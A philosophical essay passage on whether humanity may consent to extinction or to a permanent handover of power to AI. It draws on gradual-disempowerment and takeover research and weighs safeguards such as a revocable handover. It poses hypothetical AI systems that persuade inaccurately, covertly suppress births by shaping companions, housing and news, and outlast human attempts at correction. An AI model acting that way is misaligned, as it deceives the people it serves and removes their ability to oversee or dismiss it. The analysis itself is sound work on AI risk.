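Consent can be valid when it results from persuasion, but a persuasive argument can still be a bad one. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 British adults and reported in 2025 that techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Someone who agreed not to have children because of a false claim about the world those children would face hasn't given informed consent, even if nobody meant to deceive them.

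An AI that advised people to let AI replace them would also have a conflict of interest, or at least its owners might. English courts have long dealt with a smaller version of this problem when a client makes his lawyer a large gift. Judges generally presume that the lawyer influenced him improperly, unless evidence such as independent advice shows that he decided freely. Independent advice on extinction would be hard to find if everyone relied on a few AI systems that had all reached the same conclusion.

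An experiment could test whether people's agreement to end births reflects their own judgment. An AI would try to persuade one randomly chosen group that humanity should stop having children, and try equally hard to persuade another group that it shouldn't. If nearly everyone in each group ended up agreeing with the case they heard, their agreement would be evidence of the AI's skill at persuasion, and only weak evidence of their own judgment. A better process for seeking consent would have advisers with nothing to gain present each person with the best case on both sides, then ask for a decision and ask again after several years.

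Complete agreement would itself be a reason for suspicion, since people disagree even about whether the Earth is round. In the Talmud, Rav Kahana says that if every judge on a court finds a defendant guilty, the court must acquit him, and the explanation given is that such judges will no longer look for a defense. It would be even stranger for all eight billion people to want to be the last generation than for a court to be unanimous.

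Häyry and Sukenick's argument suggests that refusals are suspect too. If adults manipulate children into wanting families, someone who votes to continue the species may only be repeating what she learned as a child. This might be a good reason to tell children that they needn't become parents. But refusal doesn't have to meet the same standard as consent. A surgeon needs a patient's informed consent to operate but must accept a competent patient's refusal even if it is based on a horoscope. Chloe can likewise refuse sterilization without showing that her wish for children is free of manipulation.

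### Necessary and sufficient

Any plan to end humanity that relies on killing or compulsion needs everyone's agreement, because each person would have to waive their rights. Whether everyone's agreement would make ending humanity permissible is a separate question, which depends on whether anything besides the rights of living people could make extinction wrong.

Whether ending humanity requires everyone's consent is a separate question from whether that consent would make it permissible. Kaczmarek and Beard could agree that Chloe has a right not to be sterilized, but deny that the consent of all eight billion people alive would release us from what we owe the dead. A strict utilitarian who expected the future to be miserable might think extinction permissible whether or not everyone agreed.

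The two-threshold view makes only the first claim, so defending it doesn't require refuting Parfit, Frick or Knutzen. Even if their arguments succeed, they don't justify forcing anyone to have children. Jeremy Waldron has argued that people can have a right to do something wrong, such as giving their money to a racist party. Similarly, the thousand-year people might have been wrong to let history end. Others could have pleaded with them or offered to raise their children, but they would still have been entitled to refuse.

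## Would the two decisions stay separate once AI held power?

Chloe's refusal protects her only if somebody will enforce it. If a human government ordered her sterilization, she could go to court, and a judge, a surgeon or a police officer might refuse to take part. If an AI ran the courts, the hospitals and the police, her refusal would protect her only as far as the AI allowed.

The main objection to the two-threshold view is that when a majority gives an AI control of law, force and resources, it also gives the AI the power to end human births, which the majority had no right to end. Suppose a town may not vote to drown the families who live below its dam. It would be odd if the town could vote to give the dam to an operator nobody could ever dismiss, and then tell the families their rights were intact because the vote was only about who ran the dam.

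A supporter can reply that giving someone a power is different from using it. If Ana lends Ben her car, he could run Chloe over, but Ana has wronged Chloe only if she had reason to think he might. The objection therefore depends on how likely it is that an AI in power would end the lineage, and on whether anyone could stop it.

### Who guarantees the right?

The philosopher Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that having a right takes more than nobody happening to violate it at the moment. He defined a right as justifying a demand that society guarantee people's actual enjoyment of something against "standard threats" (quoted in Reeves, *Standard Threats*, 2015). Shue meant dangers that are common and serious but that people can do something about, so nobody can demand protection from every imaginable danger.

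Shue considered a dictatorship that reliably kept its people fed and safe. He argued that they would still have no right to food or safety, because they would have no way to insist on either if the dictator stopped providing it. He concluded that people need a say over the institutions that protect them. *Wrong about Rights*, a hostile review in the libertarian magazine Reason, gave his case for basic rights "not much more than a C", partly because a deep interest in something doesn't amount to a right to it. That may be a fair complaint about a right to food, but libertarians also believe in a right not to be killed or assaulted, the right Chloe needs here.

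Suppose a permanent AI ruler has let everyone have children for fifty years. Philip Pettit would call the AI a kind master. On Shue's account, Chloe can have children but no longer has a secure right to, because only the AI's choice prevents a ban. Reeves gives a similar example about religion. If a law forbids a faith but officials seldom enforce it, a believer they leave alone still doesn't have religious freedom, because her safety depends on their discretion.

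Human governments also have enough force to violate the rights they protect. In *Shue on Basic Rights*, Woodward (2002) argues that guaranteeing everything Shue wanted would require a world government, whose coercive power would undermine other rights that follow from Shue's argument. Chloe can't remove her own government by herself either, but she can sue it or campaign against it. Her government also depends on people's cooperation, as the Danish king did in 1848, while an AI that ran everything with machines would not.

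### How control could lead to extinction

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they can't function without them. This gives people influence beyond what they exert deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to pay for labor. A state funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, while a state funded by oil has less reason to do so and tends to be less accountable to them. If AI did most of the work, generated the tax revenue and replaced the soldiers, every state could, like an oil state, have less reason to serve its citizens.

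Once AI held power, people could die without anyone intending it. Kulveit and colleagues describe AI systems outbidding people for land, energy and raw materials, so that necessities become unaffordable even as the economy booms. Suppose Ana receives $30,000 a year and spends $20,000 on food, rent and heating. If those costs rise 5 percent a year and her income stays the same, she can't cover them after nine years. Robert Nozick's proviso would forbid the owner of the last water hole to charge her everything she had, but an AI would run the court that applied it.

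*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same progression from lost jobs to unaffordable necessities, but it takes this from a gradual-disempowerment scenario, so it adds no independent evidence. Kulveit and colleagues think extinction is a plausible outcome but don't say how likely it is. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 percent chance that people would gradually cede the Earth to AI and die out as a result.

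In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales separates three things that AI could do to people. It could dominate them, by holding illegitimate power over them; incapacitate them, so that they could no longer get food and shelter or build a decent life; or disenfranchise them, leaving them no influence over where civilization goes. Bales points out that disenfranchisement, though different from extinction, would remove a safeguard against it, because many decisions are now made by people who care whether humanity survives.

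Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI to have extremely strong powers, and that the case for expecting AI to get them is speculative. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will seize control of the world, but it is less reassuring about a handover, in which voters would give AI those powers. Bales also assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs don't care about human flourishing. Matthew Adelstein's tests are supposed to keep such AIs out of office, so much of the disagreement depends on how far anyone can trust the tests.

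In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička criticizes stories of gradual disempowerment on different grounds, arguing that they include only the feedback that makes things worse. They portray people as onlookers to their own loss of influence, although disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organized resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers struck in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. The stories also assume that AI spreads in much the same way everywhere, although Europe, China and the United States already regulate it differently.

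Jedlička is right that none of this is inevitable, and a world with several competing powers would give people more chances to change course. But resistance works best before a handover. Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The British government needed thousands of soldiers to stop them, whereas an AI government could use machines, which would have no family ties to the rioters.

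Part of the dispute is about what "control" means. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control even if no AI gains it, for example if AI disrupts the food supply and nobody can repair it. Someone can also lose control at one level and keep it at another.

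The idea of levels gives the two-threshold view some support, because Ana could lose all influence over the national budget and still decide for herself whether to have a child. But deciding is only half of control on this definition. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he can't cook. To raise a child, Ana needs food, housing and a doctor, and all three would depend on the AI that ran the economy. She also needs to be able to change her mind, since Chin and colleagues count being stuck with an old goal as a way of losing control.

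### Fewer births by choice

The lineage could also end under AI rule without anyone banning births or going hungry. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI can readily supply limitless affection and patience, which most people can't easily get from other people. They don't forecast birth rates, but it is easy to imagine many people preferring an AI partner to a human one, and fewer of them having children.

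The human population could fall quite fast. South Korean women averaged 0.72 children in 2023, about a third of what would keep the population steady. If the whole world had that rate permanently, each generation would be about a third the size of the one before. Eight billion people would become fewer than 1,300 after fifteen generations, or about 420 years. Bradshaw and colleagues thought a founding group of hunter-gatherers needed to number at least about 1,300 to be reasonably safe.

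If people knowingly chose not to have children, nobody's rights would be violated, because shared abstention doesn't require everyone's agreement. But it would be hard to tell whether they knew what they were choosing. An AI that wanted fewer humans could make AI companions a little more charming, build only one-bedroom flats, and let schools describe parenthood as a burden. Each of these could also happen innocently. If the same AI also ran the surveys and the newspapers, people would have trouble finding out whether it was trying to reduce births.

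Beliefs that discourage having children normally limit their own spread. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids sex, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and now have only a handful, because they could gain members only through conversion or adoption. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that an idea that destroys its believers tends to disappear with them. They worry that AI could remove this limit, because machines could keep spreading such an idea however few believers were left.

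There is fairly strong reason to doubt that births would fall to zero, because people who want large families in spite of everything would make up more of each generation. Even 1 percent of humanity could rebuild the population in about 400 years. People would also have centuries to notice a slow decline, but noticing would help only if they could still change housing, schools and the design of AI companions.

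### A 1 percent chance of extinction

Suppose everyone on Earth votes on a permanent handover, 40 percent vote against it, and the handover has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. The opponents number 3.2 billion, so the expected number of deaths among them is 3.2 billion × 0.01, or 32 million. The actual number would be either zero or 3.2 billion, and in the second case the 4.8 billion people who voted for the handover would die too.

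For each person, this risk is about as large as the lifetime risk of dying in a road crash. Crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, which puts the average person's lifetime risk at roughly 1 percent. Nobody asks for Chloe's consent before letting other people drive. But road deaths happen separately, so there are always survivors to look after the orphans and make the roads safer. A handover that went wrong would leave no survivors and would also end the lineage.

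Keeping humans in charge is risky too. Suppose it carries a 3 percent chance that they wipe themselves out over the same period, through nuclear war or an engineered disease, and that handing control to AI would reduce the total risk of extinction to 1 percent.

| Group | Expected deaths under human government | Expected deaths after a handover |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 billion opponents | 96 million | 32 million |
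| 4.8 billion supporters | 144 million | 48 million |

The result has reversed. The handover saves an expected 64 million of those who voted against it, and a veto would result in an expected 96 million deaths among those who voted for it.

A similar argument about whether to build superintelligence at all took place in the comments on the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström's blog. One reader would accept a 1 percent chance of extinction for a 99 percent chance that everyone could live well for a thousand years. Häggström replied that people "should be asked for permission" first, and that putting the risk as low as 1 percent took a great deal of wishful thinking. The reader answered that without superintelligence, humanity might well not survive the next thousand years anyway. When the reader asked for a calculation behind the higher estimates, Häggström declined, because he thought the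 uncertainties were so large that a calculation would only be decoration.

That warning applies to the 1 percent and 3 percent here, which are illustrations. If half of forecasters put the risk of a handover at 1 percent and half at 9 percent, and nobody could tell which half was right, the average would be 5 percent and human government would be safer again. The reversal also depends on having only two options. If a revocable handover had a risk of 0.5 percent, a permanent one would no longer be the safest choice.

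### When does a risk need consent?

The strictest rule, that nobody may impose any risk of death on a person who hasn't agreed to it, would forbid almost everything. Reeves remarks that making his morning coffee could kill his neighbor by causing a gas explosion. The rule would also forbid both options in the example with the 3 percent risk, since human government endangers the people who voted to replace it.

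Chloe could answer that creating a danger is morally different from leaving one in place. The majority would be creating the 1 percent risk, whereas she would only be declining to remove the 3 percent risk. Many philosophers accept this kind of distinction, and it strengthens her position. But her position would still forbid anyone from making coffee, and the human governments she wants to keep are the ones building the nuclear weapons.

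Nozick was strict about rights, but he didn't adopt the strict rule. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he lists three ways to treat a risky act: prohibit it, allow it if the person responsible compensates anyone actually harmed, or allow it if that person compensates everyone who faces the risk. Compensating the victims is impossible if the harm is extinction. Nozick imagined people selling their right to a payment after death so that they could enjoy the money while alive, but no company would buy a right to collect from an extinct species.

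Paying everyone who faces the risk would be very expensive. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a 1 percent risk would come to about $100,000 a person. Paying that to 3.2 billion opponents would cost $320 trillion, nearly three times what the world produces in a year. A rich AI economy might eventually afford it. But some people would refuse at any price, and Nozick thought that a policy of allowing injuries only with compensation in effect forbids those that can't be compensated.

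Nozick also discussed a proposal by the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who thought people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death in return for the freedom to impose the same risks themselves. This explains well why Chloe may drive and must put up with other drivers. It doesn't cover a permanent handover, because Chloe gains no comparable freedom to risk everyone else's life.

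A less strict rule would require consent only when the probability of harm exceeds some threshold. Nozick doubted that anyone who believes in natural rights could say where that threshold lies. He tried measuring a risk by its expected harm (the probability multiplied by the size of the harm) and setting the cutoff at the smallest certain harm that violates a right. But stealing a penny violates a right, so if a life is worth $10 million, or a billion pennies, even a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone would reach the cutoff.

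Reeves thinks the idea of a standard threat can help. He compares two countries in which somebody tortures a neighbor. One has good police and courts, and the other rarely investigates crimes in the victim's region. Only the second country has violated the victim's human rights, because it let the risk rise above an acceptable background level. This approach works well for crime, where countries have long experience of what good policing can achieve, but nobody has experience of what level of extinction risk is acceptable under an AI government.

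Thresholds also let people divide a large risk into small ones. Suppose the law required everyone's consent to any risk of extinction above 0.1 percent. A government could carry out the handover in twenty steps, each with a risk of 0.05 percent. Every step would be legal, but together they would carry a risk of about 1 percent. Nozick saw this problem with ordinary risks, where many acts that are each harmless enough add up to a serious danger. Since gradual disempowerment is by definition a series of small steps, a threshold would have to apply to the whole series.

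The remaining rule is that anyone who imposes a risk must be able to justify it to each person who bears it. Like Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, Rahul Kumar works from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which he applied to risk in *Risking and Wronging* (2015). As *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* summarizes his account, one person wrongs another by failing to treat her as someone who is owed a justification. A drunk driver who narrowly misses Chloe has therefore wronged her, even if she never notices. By the same reasoning, a reckless handover would wrong her even if the AI turned out well.

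Whether the majority could justify the risk to Chloe depends on what she stands to gain and lose. If a handover cut her own chance of dying from 3 percent to 1 percent, they would have a good answer to her objection. If human government carried no such risk, and the supporters mainly wanted AI to find cures for old age, their answer would be much weaker. A man of eighty might sensibly accept a 1 percent chance of death for another thirty years of life, but Chloe is young and can wait for safer medicine. The majority couldn't override her objection by adding up the benefits to everybody else.

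The majority would also owe later generations a justification. Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, argues that a policy can wrong people in the further future by endangering their interests. So the majority would have to consider children born under AI rule, who would live with the risk without ever getting a vote.

This is the easiest of the three rules to defend, because it permits driving and coffee without an arbitrary cutoff. It gives Chloe a claim to any precaution that would greatly reduce the danger without imposing an unreasonable burden. It doesn't give her a veto over the handover, since she might refuse a risk that the majority could justify to her.

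### Keeping the decisions apart

A country that wanted AI government and also wanted to protect births could try several precautions.

| Arrangement | What it needs in order to work | Does it depend on the AI's goodwill? |
|---|---|---|
| A constitutional right to have children | Courts and police that people control | Yes, if the AI enforces the law |
| Land and resources reserved for humans | A way to defend them | Yes, once the AI is stronger |
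| A staged transfer of power | Freedom to stop at every stage | Not at first, but yes after the last stage |
| A working power to take control back | People who can run essential services and remove the AI without its help | No, for as long as the power works |

A constitutional right would be worth having because an AI trained to obey the law might take it seriously, but by itself it would be only a promise. Shue warned that a declaration of rights is often "the substitute of the promise in the place of the fulfillment," a line quoted on Oxford University Press's blog. Bales mentions that AIs that care about people might build institutions to restrain those that don't. This would be better than relying on a single AI, but people would still depend on the caring AIs to win.

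Adelstein's proposal to leave the solar system to humans is the most generous version of reserved territory. Nozick noticed that if you own a patch of land, somebody can buy everything around it and trap you there. He said that getting exit rights from the neighbors wouldn't help, because enemies could still surround you from farther away. An AI that owned the space around the Earth could block the sunlight without entering human land.

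Reserving an income for people has a related weakness. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if the state supports everyone by taxing AI, people no longer have to worry about being priced out by the market, but they come to depend on the state. The state would no longer need their taxes and would have economic power over them.

A staged transfer lets people learn from each step. They could let an AI run the tax office for ten years before deciding about the courts. But good behavior in the early stages is weak evidence about the last one, because an AI that people can still dismiss has a reason to behave well. Early stages may also settle later ones before people have decided on them. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace. A country that plans to decide in twenty years whether to hand over its power grid might find by then that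 nobody has trained as a grid engineer for fifteen years.

The power to take control back is the only arrangement in the table that could work against an AI that had turned hostile. Chin and colleagues' account of control gives some idea of what it would require. People would have to find out that something had gone wrong without relying on the AI's own reports, decide what to do without its advice, and act through equipment it didn't run. They would need enough strength to overcome its resistance, and the groups involved would have to want roughly the same thing. Regular drills could test most of this, as hospitals test backup generators by switching off the mains.

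Keeping people in practice at jobs that machines do better would also be expensive. A rival country that didn't do this would have a richer economy and perhaps a stronger army. Kulveit and colleagues think that the more value a limit on AI's influence sacrifices, the harder companies and governments will try to get around it. They therefore expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps unless countries coordinate.

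If people did keep this power, the handover would be revocable. The seventh premise of the two-threshold view is that each person's veto over ending the lineage still works once AI has power. That premise is therefore plausible for a revocable handover. After a permanent handover, Chloe would have a veto only if the AI chose to respect it.
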